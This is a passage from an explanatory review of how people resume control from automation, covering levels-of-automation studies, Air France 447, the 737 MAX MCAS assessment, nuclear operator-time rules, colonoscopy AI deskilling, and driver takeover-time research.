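All four trends ran in the predicted direction. The evidence that automation helps in routine work is much firmer than the evidence that it harms recovery, which comes from nine studies. Tau measures only how consistent a trend is, so the value of −0.34 could come from delays of a tenth of a second or of ten seconds. The researchers used rankings because few of the original papers reported effect sizes. They treated any non-significant difference as a tie, so a small experiment could score zero just because it had too few participants.

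Onnasch and colleagues then looked at the six studies in which automation crossed from analysing information to selecting an action. The tau for recovery was −0.90, and they advised designers to keep people involved in choosing actions if recovery matters. That advice fits the idea of passive processing, but the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it seems because only two of the six studies appear to have measured recovery, with values of −0.82 and −1.00. The ten-level experiment with the boxes fits the advice poorly, because recovery depended on whether students carried out the actions themselves and showed almost no trend across all ten levels.

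### The objection from the control room

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning objected to the participants and tasks behind these numbers. Only four of the 18 studies used participants who were not students, and in one of those four, military personnel worked on a task outside their expertise. The expected pattern mostly disappeared in these four studies. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the meta-analysis may predict what happens in simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours, but denied that it gives a basis for designing a nuclear control room.

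*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), a set of slides, reanalyses four older experiments, mostly from the Halden reactor project in Norway. It describes a 2009 experiment in which automation took a simulated nuclear plant from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with failures. The researchers searched performance scores, video, simulator logs and interviews for moments when a crew had lost track of what was happening. They narrowed the candidates to 17, had experts examine each one, and concluded that the expected decline was absent. In another case, they tried to verify how much automation each of six realistic scenarios involved, but almost any classification was possible depending on the formula they chose. If that is generally true of real work, "degree of automation" may not be measurable outside a laboratory.

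Two of the experiments tested computerised procedures, which guide operators through a sequence of checks and can carry out some of the steps. In the first, at a French simulator, automation made routine work more efficient, and the researchers found no effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. The participants were mostly engineers who worked alone and did not have to use the system, so the experiment is a weak test of what licensed crews do. The second used licensed crews and seems to be the basis of the paper that began the public dispute, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020). The paper reports that awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of the prediction, and that the predicted effects on workload and performance after a failure did not appear.

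Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The fault in the scenarios was a plant valve that failed to close, and the computerised procedure kept working. A crew whose aid still works would not be expected to show the effects of losing it, and might well manage a stuck valve better with more help. This is their most serious criticism, and it bears directly on handbacks, in which the person loses the machine's help. Jamieson and Skraaning's own earlier table, from 2018, seems to support it, because it lists this experiment's performance result under routine work and leaves the column for return to manual control empty.

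The dispute over awareness is about what the questions measured. Operators rated how important various plant parameters were. Wickens and colleagues answered that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, which is what a SAGAT question would test. In the slides, Jamieson and Skraaning had defended the measure because it responded to differences between scenarios and had worked well in another experiment at the same laboratory. Those results show that the measure is sensitive to something, but not that it measures knowledge of the plant's current state.

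Wickens and colleagues also objected that eight crews in each condition might be too few to detect a real difference in performance, and that the study had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during the failures. They thought Jamieson and Skraaning had been quick to discount what the operators reported. The crews' ratings of out-of-the-loop difficulties did get worse with more automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts. The effect size was 0.20 for those ratings and 0.30 for the rise in awareness, where 1 would mean that the degree of automation explained all the variation. It is odd to rely on one set of ratings, about the importance of parameters, and set aside another that asked about the problem directly, even though operators can be wrong about their own performance.

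The control-room results support a narrower claim, that giving trained crews more help with procedures need not make them worse at handling a fault in the plant. They don't show what happens when such a crew loses that help. Among the studies of complex work that Jamieson and Skraaning assembled, only two have any result for a return to manual control: the French experiment with engineers, and Metzger and Parasuraman's 2005 study of air traffic controllers. Neither showed a trend. Two results are too few to establish that expertise protects people, but no controlled experiment has shown the lumberjack effect on recovery in such settings.

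An experiment that could settle the matter would use licensed crews, vary the degree of automation, and make the aid itself stop or give wrong advice. It would need far more than eight crews, and researchers would have to ask the crews about the plant's current state just before the failure. Simulator time with professional crews is scarce, and each crew can be surprised only once, because after one sudden failure it will expect another.

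The argument is less evenly balanced for drivers. A private motorist has no colleagues cross-checking the instruments and no regular simulator training, and when a Level 3 car hands back control, its help with steering and braking may end altogether. In those respects, motorists are closer to the students with their coloured boxes than to a reactor crew, so the laboratory findings are the better guide. Those findings predict that a motorist taking over from automation will recover less well than someone who had been driving all along, but not how many seconds the motorist will need.

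## What happens when automation stops helping pilots, plant operators and doctors?

Professionals should cope with a handback better than motorists do, because they are trained, follow procedures and seldom work alone. The crew of Air France flight 447 had these advantages and still lost an aircraft that was able to fly. On 1 June 2009 their Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes used to measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. Two copilots were at the controls because the captain was taking a scheduled rest.

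*Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, reconstructs the rest of the flight from recorders raised from the seabed 23 months after the accident.

| Seconds after disconnection | The aircraft | The crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | autopilot and automatic thrust disconnect | the copilot flying says "I have the controls" |
| 5 | a stall warning sounds briefly | he is pulling the nose up |
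| 11 | climbing | the other copilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 | the left-hand speed display is correct again | he has told the flying pilot several times to descend |
| 46 | a continuous stall warning begins | the flying pilot selects full thrust and keeps pulling the nose up |
| 97 | falling at about 10,000 feet a minute | the captain returns |
| about 130 | the stall warning, which had stopped, starts again | the flying pilot pushes the nose down |
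| 263 | hits the sea | |

### Delay, misunderstanding and skill on flight 447

Delay in taking control played almost no part in the accident. The warning sounded as the autopilot disconnected, so the crew had no time budget, and the aircraft rolled 8.4 degrees in the two seconds before anyone moved a stick. The copilot reacted faster than the average driver in the experiment by Gold and colleagues, but his takeover was very rough. He moved the stick almost from stop to stop to level the wings, and within ten seconds he had raised the nose to 11 degrees. BEA calls these inputs abrupt and excessive, and attributes them to surprise, a lack of practice at high altitude and an unfamiliar control mode.

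Hardly any of this was necessary, because even in its fallback control mode the aircraft would more or less hold its level, and the pilot had only to make moderate corrections in roll. Unlike a driver approaching a crash scene, who faces a limit that already exists, the copilot created his own by climbing. The climb slowed the aircraft, and in less than a minute it had stalled, meaning that its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. By then the original fault was clearing, since the left-hand display had been wrong for only 29 seconds.

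The crew's misunderstanding of the situation explains most of what followed. Both copilots noticed that they had lost their speed readings, but neither called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, which would have given them safe pitch and thrust settings. The messages on their central screen listed consequences of the fault but did not name it. One gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have led the pilots to think that flying too fast was the danger. An altitude alert also sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. The flight director's guidance bars reappeared on the main display and at times indicated that the pilots should raise the nose.

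The stall warning was confusing. Below 60 knots the computers rejected the measurements it depended on, so it stopped while the aircraft was deep in the stall. When the flying pilot at last pushed the nose down, the measurements became valid and the warning returned, as if he had made things worse. Neither copilot mentioned the warning aloud. The flying pilot said he had the impression that they were going fast, and BEA thinks he may have shared a common belief that this aircraft could not stall.

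The captain's return was a second takeover. He had missed the critical events and came back to an aircraft falling fast from near its cruising height, two alarms that kept interrupting each other, and colleagues who said they had tried everything. Like them, he did not identify the stall.

BEA found similar behaviour among other crews in earlier incidents. In those incidents, none of the crews who lost their speed readings in cruise applied the emergency manoeuvre, and almost all of those who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. The persistent nose-up input was probably what made flight 447 unusual. BEA lists several possible reasons for it, including the pilot's earlier wish to climb out of the cloud, but does not settle on one.

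Skill is harder to assess, because investigators cannot tell from an accident whether a pilot has lost an ability or never had it. BEA's evidence on skill is mostly about training. Neither copilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude, and they had done their stall exercises at about 10,000 feet, with a warning they expected and a response they had prepared. The flying pilot may have been recalling the stall procedure for take-off, since he held the nose near 12.5 degrees, the figure given there. In the previous six months he had logged 368 flying hours and 16 landings, or one landing every 23 hours. That fits Bainbridge's point that automation removes everyday practice, but BEA had no earlier measurement of his flying for comparison.

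### The response that Boeing assumed

BEA also criticised the reasoning that had made the loss of airspeed readings seem manageable. Designers had classed the failure as "major", a middle category, because they assumed that any crew would first steady the aircraft and then quickly find the right procedure. Boeing made a similar assumption about a system on its 737 MAX and gave it the same classification.

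The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, lowered the aircraft's nose when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. It operated only while the pilots were flying by hand. If they corrected this and the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS lowered the nose again five seconds later. Faulty sensors triggered it on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, and 346 people died. The pilots already had the controls, so they were not out of the loop in the way that a reading driver is, but they had to recognise that software was lowering the nose and switch off the motor it was using.

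According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assessed this hazard on the assumption that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted input and could counter it with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength. Boeing also assumed that they would take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the control column and would follow a memorised procedure. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, allowed manufacturers to assume this immediate response. The NTSB does not specify how many seconds "immediate" means.

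Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but on an easier event than the real crews faced. It moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, at the speed and for the time that MCAS would have moved it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor, which on the real flights also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column and alerts that the two sides' speed and altitude readings disagreed. HeraldNet quoted Dana Schulze, the NTSB's director of aviation safety, on the alerts the Ethiopian crew would have had: "That's the actual scenario that never got evaluated in the simulator".

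Three crews faced the real scenario, and each responded differently. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the captain cut power to the stabiliser motor after several nose-down movements, restored it, then cut it again when the problem returned, and the crew reached its destination. The next crew countered more than 20 movements over about six minutes but did not fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian crew apparently did cut the power, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim, and the recorder data suggest that power was back on shortly before the final dive.

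The assumption mattered because a hazard's category determines how strict the requirements are for equipment, procedures and training. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' responses. It asked the FAA to make manufacturers account for all the alerts a failure could produce, and to develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots. The investigations were still under way, and the NTSB accepted that design, training and experience also influence how quickly a crew responds. Its criticism of the test holds regardless of their outcome, because a response time measured without the alarms is a poor estimate of one measured with them.

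### The half-hour rule in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators are more pessimistic about operators. *Early initiation of safety systems*, guidance for inspectors from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, calls for safety systems to keep a plant within safe limits for about 30 minutes without operator action, starting when the need for protective action is first indicated. Operators may act sooner, and the guidance considers such actions, but the safety case should generally not depend on them. For that half hour, the plant is in effect expected to work like a Level 4 car, which does not rely on a driver to take over.

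In 1978, according to the NRC's *Item B-17*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began considering when plants could rely on operators at all. At some existing reactors, people had to switch the emergency cooling from one mode to another after a pipe broke, and the time they had depended on the size of the break. ANSI/ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), an American nuclear industry standard, then set minimum times to allow for operators' responses. A designer may give an action to a person only if the plant's physics leaves at least that much time. Otherwise, the designer has to automate the action or change the system.

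This is the time-budget equation from the motorway example, solved for a different unknown. A car's designer usually takes the handback as given and asks how early the request can come, whereas a reactor's designer starts with the time available and asks whether there should be a handback at all. According to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a General Electric conference paper, the 1984 criteria included conservative margins and delays. Engineers give an action "credit" when a safety analysis counts on it, and ANSI/ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) specifies the times an action must meet to get that credit. The latest edition, ANSI/ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how to validate and track those times. The 737 MAX assessment lacked such validation, at least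 under realistic conditions.

The 30 minutes are a design convention, not a measurement of how long operators need. The rule protects against slow responses much better than against wrong ones, because a crew that has misdiagnosed a fault can spend half an hour acting on the mistake. Regulators also could not simply apply the same number to other industries. A car at 120 km/h covers 60 kilometres in 30 minutes, and a car that could drive that far on its own after a failure would not need a driver to take over.

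### Losing the skill itself

Surprise and poor situation awareness would impair even a perfectly practised expert. Skill loss is a separate mechanism, and to isolate it, researchers have to study people who do the whole task unaided and know from the start that they will have no help. Colonoscopy makes this possible because doctors at some clinics do some examinations with AI that marks possible polyps on the camera image and others without it. Control is not handed back partway through an unaided examination, so a late or confused takeover cannot explain a fall in performance.

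*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. For 19 experienced doctors, the rate in colonoscopies done without AI was 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) in the three months before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4 per cent (145 of 648) in the three months after. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

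The fall in detection may have other explanations. Nobody assigned patients or doctors at random, and the two periods were at different times of year. Once a clinic has AI, staff may also send different patients to the rooms without it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some differences and still found lower odds of detection (an odds ratio of 0.69, where 1 would mean no change), but they could adjust only for what they had recorded. Even if the fall is real, doctors may have made less effort when the AI was off, rather than become less able.

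A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after against before (95% interval) |
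|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

The experienced Norwegian doctors are the right comparison for the Polish group. Their interval excludes the Polish odds ratio of 0.69 but allows for a smaller loss. The comparison is rough because the two trials counted different things. These doctors also gained nothing from the AI while they had it. If they largely ignored it, as Pedersen and colleagues think some may have, they had little opportunity to become dependent on it.

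Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors did their unaided examinations while still using AI for other examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Skill might therefore dip during use and recover afterwards. The Norwegian trial can't test this because it has no unaided examinations from the months with AI. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, covers unaided examinations after a clinic adopted AI and found no decline. But three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss. The same problem affects the inexperienced Norwegian doctors, whose last phase came about two years after they started. Three of them also contributed 25 or fewer examinations to that phase.

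Bainbridge worried that the next generation of operators would never learn the job by hand. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, by Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), is mildly reassuring, since it reports that trainees who had learned with AI got better results in later colonoscopies. But the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, and an aid that draws attention to polyps may teach trainees what to look for, while an autopilot does not teach flying in that way.

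The evidence that experts lose skill through using AI comes mainly from one uncontrolled comparison, which later studies have neither confirmed nor firmly contradicted. That comparison concerned a visual search, and a pilot's hand control, or ability to work out why an aircraft is losing speed, may fade at a different rate or not at all.

### What carries over from drivers

The finding from driving research that transfers best is that people regain physical control before they understand the situation. The copilot took the stick within two seconds by reflex, much as drivers seem to grip the wheel, and training had probably strengthened that reflex. Harsh first inputs also appear in both settings. Researchers usually attribute them to a tight time budget in drivers, but the copilot faced no approaching hazard, so a sudden alarm may be enough to cause them.

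Takeover times in seconds do not transfer to the crew of Air France flight 447. They come mostly from drivers who can look up and see the obstacle, whereas the copilots were in cloud at night and had to infer their situation from instruments, some of which were wrong. More time helps drivers because they can soon see from the road why they were asked to take over. As time passed on flight 447, the crew got more alarms and contradictory readings, and their understanding got worse.

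A second pilot helps only if he can see what the first is doing. One copilot could not easily see the other's sidestick, and he was not watching the climb while he read out messages. Twice he took or shared control without the two agreeing on who was flying.

Single-session simulator experiments could not detect skill loss even if it were common, because it would develop over months. Airlines check their pilots every year, but the owner of a Level 3 car may drive by hand less and less without anyone noticing the effect on their skills.

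## How long does it take a driver to take over?

Researchers have timed far more takeovers by drivers than by pilots or plant operators. Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies, nearly all in driving simulators, with 4,556 participants in total. The studies yielded 520 takeover times, each the average for one group of drivers in one set of conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment by Politis and colleagues (2018), who gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

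Most of the variation in takeover time has to come from what the drivers were doing and what they were asked to deal with. Neither reflexes nor inconsistent measurement alone can explain differences this large. Zhang and colleagues included only studies that timed drivers until they braked, steered or pressed a button, and in which drivers had their hands off the wheel beforehand. They left out experiments in which drivers could see the obstacle before the request, because nobody could tell which of the two the drivers had reacted to.

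### What speeds drivers up or slows them down

Many of the studies compared two conditions and kept everything else the same. The table gives the average difference in seconds, with each study counting equally whatever its size.

| Comparison | Change in mean takeover time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s | statistically significant |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s | statistically significant |
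| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert | +1.19 s | five or fewer studies |
| Other traffic instead of an empty road | +0.49 s | five or fewer studies |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s | statistically significant |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s | five or fewer studies |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s | statistically significant |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | statistically significant |
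| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s | five or fewer studies |

In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people drove in several conditions, so many of the times in the overall average come from drivers who had already practised. Because drivers tend to be faster on their second takeover, a motorist who has never had to take over before is likely to need longer than the 2.72-second average in comparable conditions.

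It is not certain how much faster drivers respond to sound or vibration than to a purely visual request. Yoon and colleagues (2019), whose results Liang and colleagues tabulate, tried seven combinations of visual, audible and vibrating requests on drivers who were watching a video or talking on the phone. The visual request was the slowest, but only by about 0.2 seconds compared with sound. Averages may not show the harm, which comes from drivers who fail to notice a visual signal promptly. *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*, by Jarosch, Gold and colleagues, describes an experiment in which late detection of a visual-only request moved the 95th percentile of reaction times from 5.6 to 20.1 seconds.

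### Predicting the average for a given situation

Experimenters who simulate Level 3 cars usually also give drivers something to read and a longer time budget, so a simple comparison between studies mixes the effects of all three. Zhang and colleagues separated them with a regression that also allowed for takeovers being generally faster or slower in some studies than in others.

The model's baseline is a Level 3 or higher car that issues an audible takeover request in an urgent situation, usually one with 8 seconds or less before a collision. The driver is doing a visual task without holding anything and does not have to account for other road users. The model predicts a mean takeover time of 2.15 seconds. If the driver is holding a device, the prediction rises to 2.71 seconds. If instead the driver's hands are free but the situation is not urgent, it rises from the baseline to 3.43 seconds.

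The regression works on the logarithm of takeover time, so each condition multiplies the time and does not add a fixed number of seconds. Holding a device multiplies it by 1.26 and low urgency by 1.59. For a driver with a device in hand and no urgency, the model therefore gives

2.15 × 1.26 × 1.59 ≈ 4.3 seconds

In this model, a handheld device delays a driver's takeover by a little over half a second in an emergency and almost a second when there is no hurry. The form of the equation guarantees a longer delay in less urgent situations, so that pattern is not a finding in itself, but Jarosch and colleagues also saw it in the individual experiments they reviewed.

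The model predicts the average takeover time of a group, and predicting one driver's time is much harder. Even for groups it leaves a lot unexplained, and the unexplained variation was more than three times as large between studies as within them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that driving speed, the loudness of the request and the driver's fatigue or alcohol level account for some of this variation, but too few of the original papers recorded these factors to test that.

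### Why urgency shortens takeover time

Drivers with more time take longer to take over. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they are motivated to respond, which Summala drew in a 2000 review of how quickly people brake in ordinary driving. A driver with 7 seconds before a crash scene acts at once, while a driver with a minute before a motorway exit has no reason to hurry and can finish a sentence, put down the book, adjust the seat and check the mirrors.

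Takeover time depends on both how quickly drivers can take over and how quickly they choose to. Times from emergencies come closer to what drivers can do under pressure, while times from relaxed handbacks mostly reflect how drivers choose to use the time they have. Designers want to know how long a driver needs to take over well, and neither kind of measurement quite shows that.

Comparisons of takeover times can mislead if they ignore urgency. Across the 520 averages, drivers who faced a complicated decision, such as whether to brake or change lanes, took 2.66 seconds, while those who only had to keep the car in its lane on a straight road took 3.43 seconds. Drivers facing complicated decisions were faster because experimenters mostly put those decisions in urgent scenes, and the urgency hid any extra thinking time the drivers needed.

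Liang and colleagues found 23 influences on takeover time in the literature and sorted them into two groups, the demands of the task and the capability of the driver. The grouping is sensible, but a tight deadline fits it badly because it makes the task harder and yet speeds up the takeover.

Several experiments newer than Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis suggest that the effect of the time budget is real but often smaller than 1.35 seconds. Liang and colleagues tabulate their mean takeover times:

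| Experiment | Time budgets tested | Mean takeover times |
|---|---|---|
| Dogan and colleagues (2021) | 4 and 8 s | 2.28 and 2.80 s |
| Huang and Pitts (2022) | 4 and 7 s | 1.75 and 1.79 s |
| Shahini and colleagues (2023) | 5, 8 and 10 s | 2.05, 2.45 and 2.60 s |
| Wu and colleagues (2024) | 3, 7, 11 and 15 s | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 s |

In Wu and colleagues' study, takeover times stopped increasing with the time budget somewhere beyond 11 seconds. Wan and Wu (2018) tested budgets of up to 60 seconds, and the mean takeover times Liang and colleagues read from their graphs stay between about 2 and 3 seconds. Politis and colleagues' drivers also had 60 seconds but took almost 20. They may have taken longer because a countdown showed them how much time they had, whereas drivers who only hear an alarm assume it is urgent and act. This is a guess from comparing separate experiments that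 also differed in other ways. If it is right, the wording of a request matters as much as its timing, and a car could lengthen takeover time by telling the driver not to hurry.

### What the driver was doing beforehand

The non-driving task affects takeover time mainly through the driver's hands and posture. Jarosch and colleagues describe a study by Marberger and colleagues on real roads, in which a hidden person played the part of the automation. Participants who were feeling for a particular shape in a closed bag on the back seat took 5.1 seconds on average to take over, while those who had not turned round took between 3 and 3.6 seconds. In the same study, people reading a printed magazine took 5.0 seconds to switch the automation off, and people playing Tetris on a mounted screen took 3.5. Both activities occupy the eyes and mind to a similar degree, so the difference probably comes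 from having to put the magazine somewhere.

In a 2017 simulator experiment without time pressure, Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers with a secondary task responded more slowly and that their response times varied more between drivers. Jarosch and colleagues report medians from that experiment of 4.6 seconds with no task and 6.1 seconds for drivers reading a magazine.

In emergencies the added delay is smaller and depends on whether the driver has to steer or brake. Zeeb and colleagues (2017) had drivers read an article on a tablet that was either mounted or handheld. When the drivers had to steer, holding the tablet raised the mean takeover time from 2.25 to 2.8 seconds. When they had to brake, it rose only from 2.9 to 3.1 seconds. Drivers can brake while holding a tablet, but they can't steer properly until it is out of the way.

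Visual tasks on a mounted screen have small and inconsistent effects on takeover time, and mental effort has no consistent effect. Gold's participants played a game of twenty questions during automated driving. Their eye movements showed that the game absorbed them, yet they took over as quickly as participants without a task. In another study, participants who were on the phone braked faster than those who were not. Jarosch and colleagues suggest that a demanding conversation can take a driver's attention off the road, but can also keep the driver alert. These two effects on takeover time may roughly cancel out.

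Boredom takes time to affect takeover. In one of Jarosch's experiments, drivers spent 25 minutes on either a lively quiz or a monotonous monitoring task, and the researchers found no difference in takeover time. When they extended the drive to 50 minutes, the monitoring group first braked after 2.33 seconds and the quiz group after 1.71 seconds. Typical laboratory sessions may therefore be too short to capture what happens on long motorway journeys, where a Level 3 car is most useful.

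Tasks also affect how willing drivers are to take over. Wandtner and colleagues paid participants for every text message they finished, and issued the takeover request before a sharp bend, when only a few characters remained. Participants carried on with about 70 per cent of the messages and took over with one hand on the wheel. The bend was 8 seconds away and there was no traffic, so they had reason to think this was safe, but their steering suffered. Zeeb found that people who had chosen their own task took over in 2.4 seconds, against 3 seconds for people who had been assigned one of the same type. Blanking the screen at the moment of the request also made drivers faster and feel safer, but cars can do this only with connected devices, not with printed books.

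### Older drivers

Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age on takeover time, even though older people react more slowly in simple laboratory tests. Six of the studies they analysed compared younger and older drivers directly, and in four of these the groups' average ages were more than 40 years apart. Across studies, groups of older participants did take somewhat longer (a correlation of 0.22), but older people had also taken part in different kinds of experiment, particularly those using more realistic simulators.

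Individual experiments disagree on whether older drivers take longer to take over. Liang and colleagues compare two of them. In Körber and colleagues' 2016 experiment, older drivers in heavy traffic took 3.41 seconds and younger drivers took 3.52. In Li and colleagues' 2018 experiment, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds and younger ones took 3.61. *Investigating the effects of age and disengagement in driving*, a simulator study of 76 drivers, also reports that older people took longer to respond and to decide, though 20 seconds was enough for drivers to take over.

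The two experiments in Liang and colleagues' table differed in urgency. Körber and colleagues' drivers had 7 seconds, while Li and colleagues' drivers were in no immediate danger. Perhaps everyone hurries in an emergency, but older drivers look around for longer before they act when they have time. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that older drivers compensate by being more cautious or getting less absorbed in other tasks. Testing the explanation would require an experiment that varied age and urgency together. Nearly all of the data also lack very old drivers, and researchers have asked for studies of people over 80.

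### Why the average misleads

Takeover times are right-skewed because they cannot be less than zero but have hardly any upper limit. Whether a time budget is safe depends on the slow drivers in the long upper tail.

In Körber and colleagues' experiment, younger drivers in heavy traffic with no other task took a mean of 3.52 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds. The time budget was 7 seconds, about twice the mean.

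To estimate how many drivers would miss it, one has to assume a shape for the distribution. Suppose that takeover times are lognormal, so that their logarithms follow the familiar bell curve. The curve's centre μ and width σ then follow from the mean m and the standard deviation s:

σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²), which gives σ ≈ 0.32

μ = ln(m) − σ²/2, which gives μ ≈ 1.21

Ninety-nine drivers in 100 would make their first input in less than exp(μ + 2.33σ), or about 7.1 seconds, so roughly 1 in 100 would do so only after the car had reached the crash. The next table repeats the calculation for other groups of younger drivers in the same experiment.

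| Traffic | Other task | Mean | Standard deviation | Drivers needing more than 7 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | none | 2.58 s | 0.97 s | about 1 in 600 |
| Heavy | none | 3.52 s | 1.17 s | about 1 in 90 |
| Medium | phone conversation | 3.70 s | 0.97 s | about 1 in 200 |
| Heavy | phone conversation | 3.66 s | 1.24 s | about 1 in 60 |

The group with the highest mean takeover time does not have the most late drivers. Drivers on the phone in medium traffic were slower on average than drivers with no task in heavy traffic, but their times varied less, and fewer than half as many would miss the limit. Across the literature, the mean is a better guide than this comparison suggests, because slower groups usually also vary more. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation.

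The result depends heavily on the lognormal assumption. With a normal distribution of the same mean and standard deviation, only about 1 driver in 700 in the second group would need more than 7 seconds. The lognormal is more plausible because it is right-skewed and cannot produce negative times. Zhang and colleagues also found that it fitted their collection of averages better than the normal distribution did, although a pattern among group averages may not hold for individual drivers. Many of these studies have only about 20 participants and are unlikely to include a one-in-a-hundred driver, so estimates for the slowest drivers are extrapolations.

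The true tail may be shorter than calculated, because a driver who sees the crash getting close will probably react faster. But it may also be longer, because experimenters leave participants who never respond out of the average, so the published mean is too low if anyone failed to react. Simulator studies also include few people who have fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues warn that accidents may come from such extreme cases, and that their meta-analysis cannot be used to set a safe time budget.

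If the driver also needs 2.5 seconds to change lanes, as in the motorway example, they have to make the first input within 4.5 seconds. On the same assumptions, about 1 in 6 of the drivers who were in heavy traffic and had no other task would start later.

### Simulators and real roads

Only five of the 129 studies took place in real cars, so nearly all the results above come from drivers who knew they could not be hurt. Zhang and colleagues think this could discourage drivers from hurrying. Simulator realism made no significant difference in their regression, but even a very realistic simulator does not put drivers in danger.

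Takeovers recorded on the road look much quicker. Liang and colleagues cite Favarò and colleagues (2019), who collected 1,143 takeovers by people testing automated cars for four manufacturers. Mean takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds across manufacturers, and Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds. Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017) report in *Transition to Manual* that Google's test drivers took 0.84 seconds on average over 272 events.

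The gap between 1.14 seconds in real cars and 2.72 seconds in simulators is at least as much a difference between drivers as between settings, although Liang and colleagues attribute it to the setting. Test drivers are professionals whose job is to watch the road and be ready for the software to fail, and their hands are free, while simulator participants in a Level 3 study are often reading. Zhang and colleagues' regression predicts a takeover time of 1.62 seconds for Level 2 drivers, who are supposed to supervise, and 2.15 seconds for the baseline driver. That difference accounts for some of the gap without any move from simulator to road. Disengagement records are useful for judging how quickly an attentive expert can step in, but they would be a dangerous basis for a Level 3 time budget.

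Eriksson and colleagues made a fairer comparison. They had 26 people drive on a simulated motorway and 12 others drive a Tesla with Autopilot on the M40 and M42 in England. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a recorded voice asked the driver to hand control to the car or to take it back. Nothing was wrong on the road, and the researchers told drivers to comply only when they felt it was safe.

| | Simulator | Motorway |
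|---|---|---|
| Fastest takeover | 1.97 s | 1.21 s |
| Median takeover | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
| Slowest takeover | 25.75 s | 15.41 s |

The median takeover was about a second and a half quicker on the motorway than in the simulator. Eriksson and colleagues attribute this mainly to people feeling more at risk on a real road, and cite earlier studies of other in-car tasks that found similar differences. They acknowledge that the two groups also differed in other ways. The motorway drivers had done extra training for insurance purposes and were used to driver-assistance systems. They could take over by steering, braking or pushing a stalk, while the simulator drivers had to find a button on a touch screen. With only a dozen motorway drivers, it is impossible to tell how much each difference contributed.

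The researchers also report a correlation of 0.97 between the simulator and motorway times and take it as strong evidence that simulators reproduce the pattern of real takeovers. The two groups were different people, so the researchers sorted each set of times from fastest to slowest and correlated the sorted lists. This makes the evidence weaker than it sounds, because two sorted lists nearly always correlate strongly. The result shows that the times were spread similarly in both places, with a long tail of slow responses, but it can't show that a change which slows drivers in a simulator would also slow them on the road.

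In emergencies, the gap between simulated and real driving seems smaller, though the evidence is thinner. Jarosch and colleagues describe a validation study by Gold and colleagues (2017) that compared a moving-base simulator with a real test track and found similar takeover times in a critical situation. This fits the idea that motivation explains much of the variation, since a driver who must act at once has little room to respond more slowly in one setting than the other. However, people on a test track expect something to happen, so the result may not hold on public roads.

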